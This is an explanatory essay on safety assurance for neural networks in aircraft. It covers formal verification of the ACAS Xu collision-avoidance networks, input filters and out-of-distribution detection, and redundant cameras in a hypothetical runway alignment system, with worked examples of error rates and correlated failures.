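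In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace describes similarly mixed results for a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which was analysed with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its own aircraft away, as the engineers expected. But when an intruder was approaching and already at the minimum distance, the aircraft did not turn away. A test set can easily miss this sort of gap, which occurs where a mistake is most dangerous.

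### The size of network that verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 properties and refuted 47. One of the three, PyRAT, proved the first property in the table above for all 45 networks, taking less than three seconds per network. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove it for 41.

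The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, also did well on much larger networks:

| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Problems settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, a classifier of photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

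The program settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. It also won a year earlier with 2,575, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, but the two totals are not directly comparable because the earlier one came from a smaller set of benchmarks.

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner left 77 transformer problems unsettled, although VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers. Difficulty also depends on the kind of arithmetic in the network and the size of the region. The image problems concern only small changes to particular pictures, whereas an ACAS Xu property can cover a large share of all possible encounters. The organisers of some image benchmarks removed the easy problems beforehand, so the scores somewhat understate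 what verifiers can do.

### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

Proofs of this kind cover one calculation by the network. In an encounter, the network gives new advice every second, and each manoeuvre changes the inputs to the next calculation. A network could satisfy the property about an intruder directly ahead at every step by advising a strong left turn one second and a strong right turn the next, and the aircraft would still fly almost straight into the intruder.

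A closed-loop analysis therefore includes the motion of the aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, made assumptions that favoured the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice at once and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all near collisions, meaning less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation, into small sets by position, heading and speed.
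2. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that led to the near collision. To make this a finite check, they rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid before running the networks.
4. They repeated the last two steps until no earlier states remained, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

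Reaching that distance means the rounded system can allow a collision from an ordinary starting position. When this happened, Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original, unrounded system also allowed a collision. They could guarantee the rounded version's safety only under stricter assumptions about the speed of the system's own aircraft.

The collisions are more certain than that guarantee, because the analysis checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at the maximum speed of 1,200 feet per second, close by 2,400 feet between checks. The danger zone is only 1,000 feet wide, so they could pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran note that established methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

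*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) reports a more favourable result for other networks inspired by the ACAS X family. Its method uses a verifier to bound the networks' advice, then follows every way an encounter can develop if the aircraft's motion stays within set limits. The method proved networks safe for horizontal and for vertical manoeuvres. With looser limits on the motion, potentially unsafe encounters appeared, although changes to the controllers, such as a lower penalty for issuing alerts, could restore the guarantee. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they analysed different networks under different assumptions. But a closed-loop proof needs a premise about how pilots and aircraft behave, and the result can depend on that premise.

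### Falling back where the proof fails

Engineers can use both the network and the table. They divide the inputs into boxes and try to prove, for each box, that the network gives only advice that the table gives at nearby inputs. The aircraft uses the network in the boxes where the proof succeeds and the table everywhere else. The switch just compares five numbers with stored limits, which conventional software assurance can handle.

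If the proof failed for 5 per cent of the table, the aircraft would have to store about 100 megabytes of the table, more than thirty times the size of all 45 networks. The design assumes that the table is safe. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a simulated encounter in which the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and so avoided a near collision. Under a rule that the network must match the table, this earlier alert would have been an error.

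Cofer describes a different fallback. A monitor predicts where the aircraft would go under the network's plan and under a conventional backup plan, then selects one. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network. This arrangement needs no proof about the network, but the safety argument depends on the monitor's predictions and the backup.

### The premises that remain

After a successful proof, an engineer still needs four premises to conclude that the component behaves safely in service:

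```
V1  A component with the proved property behaves safely
V2  Every input that arises in service lies in the region
V3  The proof is correct
V4  The software on the aircraft keeps the property that
    the verified model has
```

The conclusion follows deductively, and nothing on the list requires the qualification data to represent the operating conditions. Engineers therefore do not need the GE team's premise B2 for any property they can prove. They would still need B2, or a statistical substitute, for requirements they can only test.

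The closed-loop results show how V1 can fail. V2 is fairly easy to support for a collision-avoidance network, because ordinary software can check that each reading is within its limits. But a faulty sensor can still report a wrong distance that is within those limits. The proof then covers the advice for the reported distance, which may be wrong for the actual distance.

V3 is less certain than one might expect of a proof, because verifiers are large programs with bugs. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed verifier in the competition, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They counted one such result from the winner and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers had built in two months with an AI coding tool. The count probably misses some errors, since the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another verifier produces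 a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the verifier ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, while the winner reported 123. ACT may be right, but it gave wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the makers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed most cases with counterexamples and warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate, simpler program can check, which would be a better safeguard.

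V4 is separate because many verifiers model exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one computer and satisfied it on another. Because rounding can change results, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, ask for evidence about both the trained model and the executable version made from it. Rounding is less of a problem when there is a margin between the output and the required limit. In the hand-worked example, the output never exceeds 1 and the requirement allows 1.5, so a rounding error of 0.0001 makes no difference. But when two pieces of advice have almost equal scores, there may be no margin.

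### Writing down every image of a runway

Cofer proposes starting with networks whose inputs are a small number of well-defined sensor readings, even at level A, and explicitly excludes images. For the GE team's runway network, which has only 32 hidden units, the difficulty is stating the region and the property, not the network's size.

A region in which each of the 128 pixels can take any brightness would contain every runway image, so V2 would be true. Nearly everything else in it would be static, for which there is no right answer. The requirement also compares the output with the aircraft's true position, which even a real image does not contain as a number that a verifier could use.

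Most image benchmarks start from a known picture and let each pixel change slightly, for example by 1/255 of the brightness range. The right answer stays the same, so the property to be proved is easy to state. Such a proof covers faint camera noise but not a new shadow, and it applies only near pictures that someone has already collected. The assurance argument therefore still depends just as much on whether those pictures represent the operating conditions.

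Another benchmark, MetaRoom, covers movements of the camera. For each pixel, the region runs from the darkest to the brightest value that the pixel takes during the movement. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre either way. At that scale, covering one metre of travel in a single direction would take 50,000 proofs.

A more ambitious approach puts a neural network that generates images in front of the network being verified. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent all other variation in the scene. Because the true position is an input, engineers can state properties about it. Nine verifiers settled all 60 problems about whether the controller stays close to a simpler formula. In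 the reported results, it did in 59 problems, and the verifiers found a counterexample in the other.

These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. To apply them to a real aircraft, an engineer would have to show that every real image is among those images, or close enough to one of them. Two numbers would have to account for all the effects of light, weather, worn paint and dirt on the lens. A generator trained only on pictures of dry concrete is unlikely to produce a convincing wet runway, so whether the proofs apply still depends on whether the pictures used to train the generator are representative.

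## Input filters and the premise that the model stays within its training

A proof covers only the inputs in its region, and a distance bound is useful only for inputs near a sample. Engineers can keep a model inside such a region by putting an input filter in front of it. In the GE team's component, the filter blocks off-nominal inputs, which Paul and colleagues define in their 2026 report by comparison with the training data. An argument that relies on a filter has three premises:

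```
F1  The filter blocks every input outside a region R
F2  The model's output is safe to use for every input inside R
F3  It is safe to have no output whenever the filter blocks an input
```

Any input that the filter doesn't block lies inside R, so it follows deductively that the component responds safely whatever the input.

Argument designers add F1 because it makes F2 easier to support. With a filter, the battery monitor's data only have to cover R, rather than everything a broken sensor might report. Paul and colleagues wrote in 2023 that networks are well understood to be unreliable when they extrapolate beyond their training data. A network interpolates between training samples, and the quality of its answers there depends on how densely the samples fill the area. F2 therefore still requires data without large gaps inside R.

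### How a filter decides

The simplest filter compares each reading with a lower and an upper limit. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines such limits for a self-parking car. It divides visibility in fog into five grades, from more than 1,610 metres to less than 60, and sets similar bands for light, rain, snow and speed.

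Someone still has to choose the filter's limits. The battery monitor's permitted range of 0 to 40 volts is far wider than the range in its training data, but limits taken from those data may be too narrow. The data came from laboratory cells charged to only 4.2 volts, while the monitor must call for maintenance when the battery voltage is below 17 volts. Unless the software first converts the battery's voltage to that of a single cell, a filter with the narrower limits would reject readings from every healthy battery.

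Range checks also miss unusual combinations of ordinary readings. The battery data only go down to about 70 per cent health, so a battery at 60 per cent is outside their range, but its voltage, current and temperature may each be within limits.

Rules that combine several conditions can help, but they need careful review. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive some automatically from simulated drives, and two of their rules conflict. For the same light, visibility and sun angle, one excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while the other allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain is no heavier than 1.84 centimetres an hour. A car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain under those conditions would be both inside and outside its operational design domain (ODD).

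Range checks are almost useless for images, since every pixel of every image lies between black and white. Image filters instead calculate a score for how unfamiliar the input is and block it if the score passes a threshold. ADIMA's autoencoder, for example, identifies unfamiliar devices by how badly it rebuilds their curves. Other filters use distance, density or uncertainty.

A distance score measures how far an input is from the training data, often using features that the network computes in its last hidden layer. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each feature normally varies:

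```
distance(x) = (f(x) − m) × S⁻¹ × (f(x) − m)ᵀ
```

Here f(x) is the list of features for input x, m is their average for the nearest class of training examples, and S describes how the features vary together. For a single feature with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an input value of 16 scores ((16 − 10) / 2)² = 9.

A density score estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites a 2019 finding that generative models can rate unfamiliar data as more probable than their training data. As a simplified example, suppose 128 pixels vary independently around a medium grey, each following a bell curve. The most probable image is then uniform grey, although nearly all samples are about 11 standard deviations away from it. A density filter would therefore give its best score to a blank grey frame from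 a broken camera.

An uncertainty score measures how uncertain a model's prediction is. For a classifier, the score is usually the probability assigned to the most likely class. The runway network outputs two numbers rather than class probabilities, so it would need another measure, such as the disagreement among several separately trained networks. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes using such a group to detect unfamiliar inputs, with a runway camera as the main example.

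### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

All these scores try to measure unfamiliarity, but safety depends on whether the answer is wrong. Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would help in only one of these three cases:

| Runway image | Network's answer | Effect of a perfect novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| A replacement camera makes the picture darker than any training image | Wrong | It blocks the image and prevents the error |
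| An ordinary view of a dry runway in daylight | Wrong | It passes the image, and the error goes through |
| A familiar runway under a familiar sky, in a combination absent from training | Right | It blocks the image, and the aircraft loses a good answer |

Usually nobody can tell at runtime whether the model's answer for a new image is correct without more context than the training data provides, so Paul and colleagues leave errors on ordinary images for other parts of the system to catch.

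Valentin considers inputs that are new but harmless. Suppose each image has two features, each of which can be A or B, and the training data contain AA, AB and BA but never BB. It is unclear whether a filter should block BB if the network handles it well. Valentin proposes withholding random combinations from training and then testing the network on them. An engineer could use the results to decide which new combinations the filter should let through.

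Researchers don't agree on what counts as "out-of-distribution", their usual term for such inputs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some apply it only to classes of object absent from training, while others include changes of style or context. A filter should pass a snow-covered runway under the narrow definition, because it is still a runway, but block it under the wide one. In 2026, Paul and colleagues listed the definition of "off-nominal" for complex inputs as an open question, so F1 doesn't yet have an agreed meaning for images.

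### What the error rates amount to

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is off-nominal, and that the filter detects 95 per cent of these while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the others. Out of a million inputs:

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-nominal | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Nominal | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The filter misses 50 off-nominal inputs and blocks 9,990 nominal ones. Fewer than one in eleven of the inputs it blocks are off-nominal. Among the inputs that reach the model, the filter reduces the share of off-nominal ones from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. This is a useful improvement, but it falls short of F1, the claim that none get through.

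Researchers usually report a different figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the detector rates a random off-nominal input as stranger than a random nominal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The filter in this example has a high AUROC, at least 0.94, despite its many false alarms, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare off-nominal inputs are. For cases where such inputs are rare, *Epistemic Deep Learning* recommends a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are justified.

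Suppose the runway camera takes ten pictures a second for 30 seconds after touchdown. A filter with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would block an average of three good pictures per landing. The steering system can probably manage if one picture is missing, but pictures from the same landing resemble each other, so false alarms are likely to cluster. In the extreme case, the filter would block every picture on one landing in a hundred and none on the rest.

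### When blocking an input is itself a failure

F3 is easy to support for the self-parking car because the car can stop, and its safety requirement forbids colliding with a pedestrian only while the car is moving. F3 is harder to support for an aircraft that has just touched down, because it cannot simply stop.

Paul and colleagues' safety assessment includes this danger. In one of its two failure conditions for the runway network, the filter blocks out-of-distribution images and the network produces no output. They give changes to sensors, calibration or processors as example causes. They rate the loss of steering data from all the cameras as catastrophic. They do not explain how the filter could cause that loss, but an update installed on every camera at once could make all the images out-of-distribution.

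Safety measures often create hazards of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system, which reduces the danger of fire but adds new hazards if it fails. Whether the filter is worth having depends on the balance. Let *h* be the chance that an off-nominal input causes harm if it reaches the model, and *r* the chance that a rejection causes harm. Over a million inputs:

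```
harm the filter prevents:  950 × h
harm the filter causes:    10,940 × r
```

With these error rates, the filter makes the system safer only if *r* is less than about a twelfth of *h*. A stricter threshold catches more off-nominal inputs but also blocks more good ones. Engineers therefore can't choose the threshold until they know what the rest of the system does when it gets no answer.

### When detection can be learned at all

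Engineers can collect nominal inputs but not every possible off-nominal input. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study what a detector can learn from nominal samples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough of these samples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule for every pair of nominal and off-nominal distributions under consideration.

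They prove that no algorithm can do this for all possible pairs. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can arise from both distributions. For example, a stain on the runway and a speck on the lens can produce the same image. Even without overlap, if the detector is a fully connected network, the type used for the runway, detection is learnable only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but this gives little practical assurance because even a 128-pixel image can take about 10³⁰⁸ forms.

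Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, look for assumptions that make OOD detection easier to learn. In some cases they can state in advance how many samples are enough, while in others an algorithm can succeed but the number of samples it needs depends on the unknown distributions.

| Assumption about nominal and off-nominal inputs | Is detection learnable? |
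|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No |
| A gap of known minimum size separates them | Yes, and with a known number of samples if the nominal region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and one distribution's density changes no faster than a known limit | The same |
| They do not overlap, and the nominal region is convex (without dents or holes) | Not with two or more inputs |
| As above, and the nominal distribution has a density | Yes, but with no number known in advance |

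When the gap is known, the detector accepts an input only if its distance from some nominal sample is no more than the gap. It can never accept an off-nominal input, but it blocks nominal ones until there are samples close to nearly all of them. If each input value runs from 0 to 1 and the gap is 0.1, one sample in each sufficiently small cell would be enough. That takes about 6.4 million cells for the battery's five readings at one moment, and about 3 × 10⁴² for all 25 input values. The real inputs may occupy far fewer cells, but that claim needs evidence.

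A gap is also unlikely when conditions vary continuously. If an ODD allows drizzle but excludes downpours, rain can fall at any intensity in between, and images just inside the limit look almost the same as images just outside it. A bound on how fast the density changes may still help, but engineers would have to know the bound. If an instrument measures the condition, a range check can enforce the limit, so it doesn't have to be learned.

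Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. This may be true of a benchmark that compares photographs of animals and textures, but an applicant would have to show that it is also true of the conditions around a runway.

### How well detectors do on images

Published detectors can do well on one kind of out-of-distribution image and fail on another. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector based on Mahalanobis distance would flag pictures of dogs. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

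To find out how much a better detector could achieve, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier to separate the networks' features for familiar and foreign images. The classifier learned from examples of both, an advantage a real filter never has, but it still couldn't clearly separate the most difficult sets. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as a limit for any method that uses those features, although strictly it is a limit only for linear separation.

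Choosing the most informative features for a known foreign set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features chosen for one foreign set worked less well on others. Tuning a filter to detect fog may therefore make it worse at detecting fresh tar.

Uncertainty scores fail for a different reason. A classifier can be unsure about an ambiguous but ordinary picture and confident about a foreign one that has the features the classifier relies on. Li and colleagues also examined larger models, more data, groups of networks and training on sample outliers. They conclude that none of these solves the basic problem, because the network still learns to tell its own classes apart, which is a different task from recognising foreign inputs.

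The same problem could affect a filter that uses the runway network's own features. Training rewards the network for finding a centreline, not for distinguishing runways from taxiways, so a taxiway could produce familiar features and a confident estimate of the wrong centreline. A separate filter that works on the image itself would avoid this weakness but have others, as the grey frame and ADIMA's misidentified green LED show.

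### Where the coverage premise goes

If the system measures a quantity reliably, a range check on that quantity removes part of the coverage premise. Engineers can test the check at its limits as they would any conventional software, and the data then have to cover only the values within those limits.

A learned score mostly replaces the coverage premise with a premise about the filter. If a filter detects 59 off-nominal inputs out of 59, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it detects at least 95 per cent of them, but only if those 59 are a random sample of the off-nominal inputs that will occur in service. The GE team planned to use the qualification data for this test, but those data contain at best the abnormal inputs that someone foresaw. This makes F1 harder to support than the original premise, since nominal conditions have a written description. Adding simpler guards around the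 filter, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, doesn't solve this, because a conventional check can't detect fresh tar either.

A filter that accepts only inputs close to a tested sample is a better trade-off, because gaps in the test data then lead to missing answers instead of wrong ones. In the battery example, the error was at most 1 percentage point at each tested temperature and changed by at most 0.7 points per degree. If the laboratory had skipped every test between 20 and 35 °C, the error at 27.5 °C could reach 1 + 0.7 × 7.5 = 6.25 points. A filter that blocks temperatures more than 2.5 degrees from a test would allow no answers between 22.5 and 32.5 °C, and every answer it did allow would have an error of at most 2.75 points.

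This version still needs the limit on how fast the error changes. A filter that receives only the model's inputs also can't react to a condition that leaves them unchanged, such as a worn battery that gives the same readings as a new one. But where the system has a safe fallback, such as recharging the recorder's battery on a fixed schedule, missing answers are much easier to tolerate than wrong ones. On the runway, missing answers may be just as dangerous. If so, an applicant would need data that cover the operating conditions almost as fully as before, now to show that the filter will let enough images through on every landing.

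## Redundancy and downstream checks: the runway alignment case

An input filter lets through ordinary images, including those the network gets wrong, so a later part of the system has to catch those errors. In their 2026 report, Paul and colleagues attempt this with redundancy. Their hypothetical runway system has three cameras, three networks and a flight management system that compares the networks' outputs.

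The runway alignment case was chosen from four candidates by scoring each against weighted criteria. Publishability and an existing AI implementation had a weight of 9, safety criticality had 1, and existing verification evidence had 0. The report is therefore a test of how well the arguments work for a level A system, not an attempt to prove that this system is safe.

### Three cameras and one decision

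The cameras sit on the nose, the left wing and the right wing. Each feeds its own perception subsystem, made up of an input filter and a network. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates with information from other sensors before it decides on a steering correction.

In one version of the system a person can override the autopilot, and in the other nobody can. Paul and colleagues suggest that automatic landing could serve as a backup when pilots are incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. They rate failure as catastrophic in both versions, and their safety assessment traces it through three levels:

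| Level | Output missing | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No lateral steering | Incorrect lateral steering |
| The three perception subsystems together | No correction data from any of them | Dangerously misleading correction data |
| One network | The filter blocks unfamiliar images, for example after a sensor update | Noise, tilt or stretching absent from the training data upsets the answer |

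The report gives these failure conditions as examples and states that others exist. It therefore does not establish premise C1, that the safety assessment identifies every failure condition.

### Data from one wing

The simulated images all come from a camera on the right wing of the aircraft, a Cessna 208B. Paul and colleagues use the network trained on all 179,327 training images. The table compares its combined squared error for distance and heading with that of the versions trained on a single kind of light:

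| Light in the test images | Network trained on that light alone | Network trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Morning | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Overcast | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Night | 21.6 | 15.7 |

Training on all four conditions made the network somewhat less accurate in each kind of daylight and somewhat more accurate at night. If the error figures add squared metres to squared degrees, and distance accounts for nearly all of the night error, the network's distance estimate is typically off by about 4 metres at night.

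An engineer cannot tell from an average squared error how often the network is dangerously wrong. A value of 3.24 could come from an error of 1.8 on every image, or from an error of 18 on one image in a hundred and none on the rest. Engineers state failure probabilities for conventional sensors, and Paul and colleagues list how to do the same for such models as an open question. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) addresses the related problem of deriving a model's performance requirements from the safety assessment of the aircraft.

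The dataset contains no images from the nose or the left wing. Images from either position would show the runway from an angle missing from the right-wing training data, and a good filter might block all of them. Each position probably needs its own data, so the test results support at most one of the three channels.

The requirements have gaps too. They require the heading angle during approach and landing, although the images show an aircraft already on the ground. None covers the sideways distance, which the flight management system also uses. A reviewer checking the requirements against the stakeholders' needs should notice both problems.

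### Why an ordinary mistake counts as a failure

Paul and colleagues count a wrong answer to a new but nominal image as a failure condition because it can be as dangerous as a fault. If the right-wing network places the aircraft 3 metres left of the centreline when the aircraft is exactly on it, the flight management system may steer the aircraft to the right.

The 2023 version of C2 relied on the component's own requirements, which cannot mitigate such a mistake because neither the filter nor the network can detect it. Paul and colleagues therefore added redundant cameras and networks, and extended C2 to cover requirements on downstream components.

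The two sets of premises compare as follows:

| Property | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements address every stakeholder constraint, and there is a way to verify them. The development data contain no malicious inputs. The component will handle off-nominal inputs correctly. | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable. The development data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples. Nobody uses the model outside the scope of the desired behaviour. |
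| Correctness | The engineers used the intended development data. The qualification data are an appropriate proxy for the operating conditions. The component meets its requirements and handles off-nominal inputs. | The training process and the qualification data are suitable. Tests with those data verify both the trained model and the version on the aircraft's hardware. |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every harmful failure mode (C1). The component's requirements mitigate each one (C2). The component is correct. | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition, including ordinary mistakes (C1). Requirements on the component or on downstream components mitigate each one (C2). |

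Intent now also depends on suitable data, so an applicant whose data includes no images of wet runways may be unable to show either intent or correctness.

The 2026 explanation of innocuity does not mention correctness. However, a requirement mitigates nothing unless the component meets it. For innocuity to follow deductively, the argument needs two more premises:

```
C1  The safety assessment identifies every failure condition
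C2  Requirements on the component or on downstream components
    are sufficient to mitigate each one
C3  The component meets its share of these requirements
C4  The downstream components meet theirs
```

C3 is weaker than full correctness. Paul and colleagues leave C4 to the existing standards, which is reasonable for conventional software such as a flight management system. Their example is weakest on C2.

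### When the outputs agree

The report contains one downstream requirement. The flight management system must announce that it cannot determine the lateral position when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If "all three disagree" means that no two outputs match, the requirement works out like this:

| The three outputs | Announcement? | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Two right, one wrong | No | Safe if the system ignores the odd one out, but no requirement tells it to |
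| Two wrong and matching, one right | No | A majority vote follows the wrong pair |
| Three wrong and matching | No | The aircraft follows the wrong value without warning |
| All different for ten cycles | Yes | Someone or something has to take over |
| All different, except that two match by chance in every tenth cycle | No | The count keeps restarting |
| One blocked by its filter, the other two different | Unclear | The requirement assumes three outputs |

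A stricter reading, in which any mismatch counts, would cover the second case, but it would also let one faulty camera trigger an announcement when the other two were right. Neither reading covers three matching wrong values, so C2 is false for that failure unless another requirement deals with it.

The outputs are decimal numbers that will almost never be identical, so the requirement needs a tolerance, but Paul and colleagues give none. With errors of around 4 metres at night, a tolerance of 1 metre could produce constant announcements. With a tolerance of 8 metres, outputs would count as matching even when they placed the aircraft on opposite sides of the centreline.

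The length of a cycle is also missing. An aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second with its nose 2 degrees off the centreline drifts about 1 metre sideways every second. It would drift about 1 metre before the announcement at ten images a second, but about 10 metres at one image a second, the rate in the dataset.

Restarting the count can hide a persistent problem. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar weakness in the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other objects, so it never worked out her path.

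Even a timely announcement does not steer the aircraft. A pilot could take over, but there may be nobody to respond in the version with no human override, or when the pilots are incapacitated, which is the situation that motivated the system. The safety assessment classifies both loss of steering and wrong steering as catastrophic, so the announcement has to trigger some other safe action. Paul and colleagues call redundancy a simple notional example and say the failure can be mitigated in several other ways, so the gaps in this requirement are not an objection to downstream mitigation in general.

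### Independent failures and shared causes

Redundancy is attractive because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose each of the three networks gives a dangerously wrong answer on one landing in 1,000, independently of the others. All three then fail on 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁹ of landings, which is close to the target for level A.

That figure is relevant only if one right answer out of three is enough to keep the aircraft safe, but a majority vote needs two. If failures are independent, at least two networks fail on about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of landings, 3,000 times as often as all three do. If two networks give the same wrong answer, they outvote the third. If all three outputs differ, the system needs a fallback.

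The assumption of independence matters even more. If 1 per cent of each network's failures have a cause that affects all three, the three fail together on at least 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ of landings:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Landings on which all three fail |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁹ |
| One in a million | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ |

Adding a fourth camera would barely change the last three rows, because the common cause would affect that camera too.

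Several common causes of failure are possible. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses a similar system that follows the centreline while taxiing on a wet runway at dusk, and lists invisible or obscured markings as one initiating cause of the system's main hazard. If rubber or standing water hides the line, none of the three cameras will capture it, even if all are working. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) includes night, rain and low visibility among the conditions for autonomous taxiing, and each of these can impair every camera at once. The networks may also share preprocessing software, a simulator and a training procedure.

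Installing the versions trained on afternoon, morning and overcast runway images together would add diversity but would not help at night. An engineer might hope that different training data would lead to different mistakes, but their errors on night images were 69, 103 and 78 respectively. All three would do badly on the same landings, although these figures do not show whether their wrong answers would match.

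### Inputs that are hard for every network

Networks can fail together even when they have no fault in common. Engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to one specification and the system compares the results. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found that such programs did not fail independently. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises the theory that Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, developed to explain this. According to the theory, some inputs are hard for every team, even when the teams work separately.

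Suppose that 1 per cent of landings are hard. Each network has a one in ten chance of failing on a hard landing, independently of the others, and never fails on the rest. Each network still fails on one landing in 1,000 overall, but all three fail together on one in 1,000 of the hard landings, which is 10⁻⁵ of all landings. This is the same result as in the common-cause example, although here the networks fail independently on any given landing.

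In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. They also found that many failures coincided.

There is similar evidence for learned models. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same data and compared their errors. In predicting Californian house prices, every pair of models had positively correlated errors, and the correlation was strong between two neural networks of different sizes. On small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. Adding a different kind of model can therefore help more than adding a similar network.

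Even a weak correlation is a serious problem when failures have to be very rare. If two networks each fail with probability p, and r is the correlation between their failures, then:

```
P(both fail) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)
```

| Correlation r, with p = 0.001 | Both networks fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 1,400 |

The experimental results can't be used directly in this formula. The house-price figures measure whether errors of any size rise and fall together, and the image figures use a different measure of correlation. The models were also trained on small samples with no attempt to maximise accuracy, and they all received the same inputs, whereas three cameras receive different pictures, so mud on one lens doesn't affect the other two. But separate cameras don't help when the runway itself is misleading. *The Illusion of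 Independent Quorums* (2026) likewise argues that using different AI models in a voting group does not prevent a joint failure if they all rely on the same faulty evidence.

An applicant could try to show by testing that common causes are rare enough. To keep the rate of triple failures near 10⁻⁹, no more than about one failure in a million may have a common cause. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 million failures of one network, none of them shared. At one failure in 1,000 landings, that would require 3 billion landings, as many as testing the whole system directly. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise conclude that independence cannot feasibly be validated, and call the multiplication argument "simplistic". But they think engineers can establish modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is absent. For the runway system, a useful first step would be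 to run all three networks on the same landings and look for shared mistakes.

### Layers that work differently

Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend diversity, but as one layer of protection among several. Their model is a nuclear power station. A control system runs the plant efficiently, and a limitation system intervenes when the plant approaches the edge of its safe range. If both fail to keep the plant within that range, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Engineers build the first two carefully, but the safety claim depends on the third, which they can assure to a much higher standard. The limitation system is valuable because it reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

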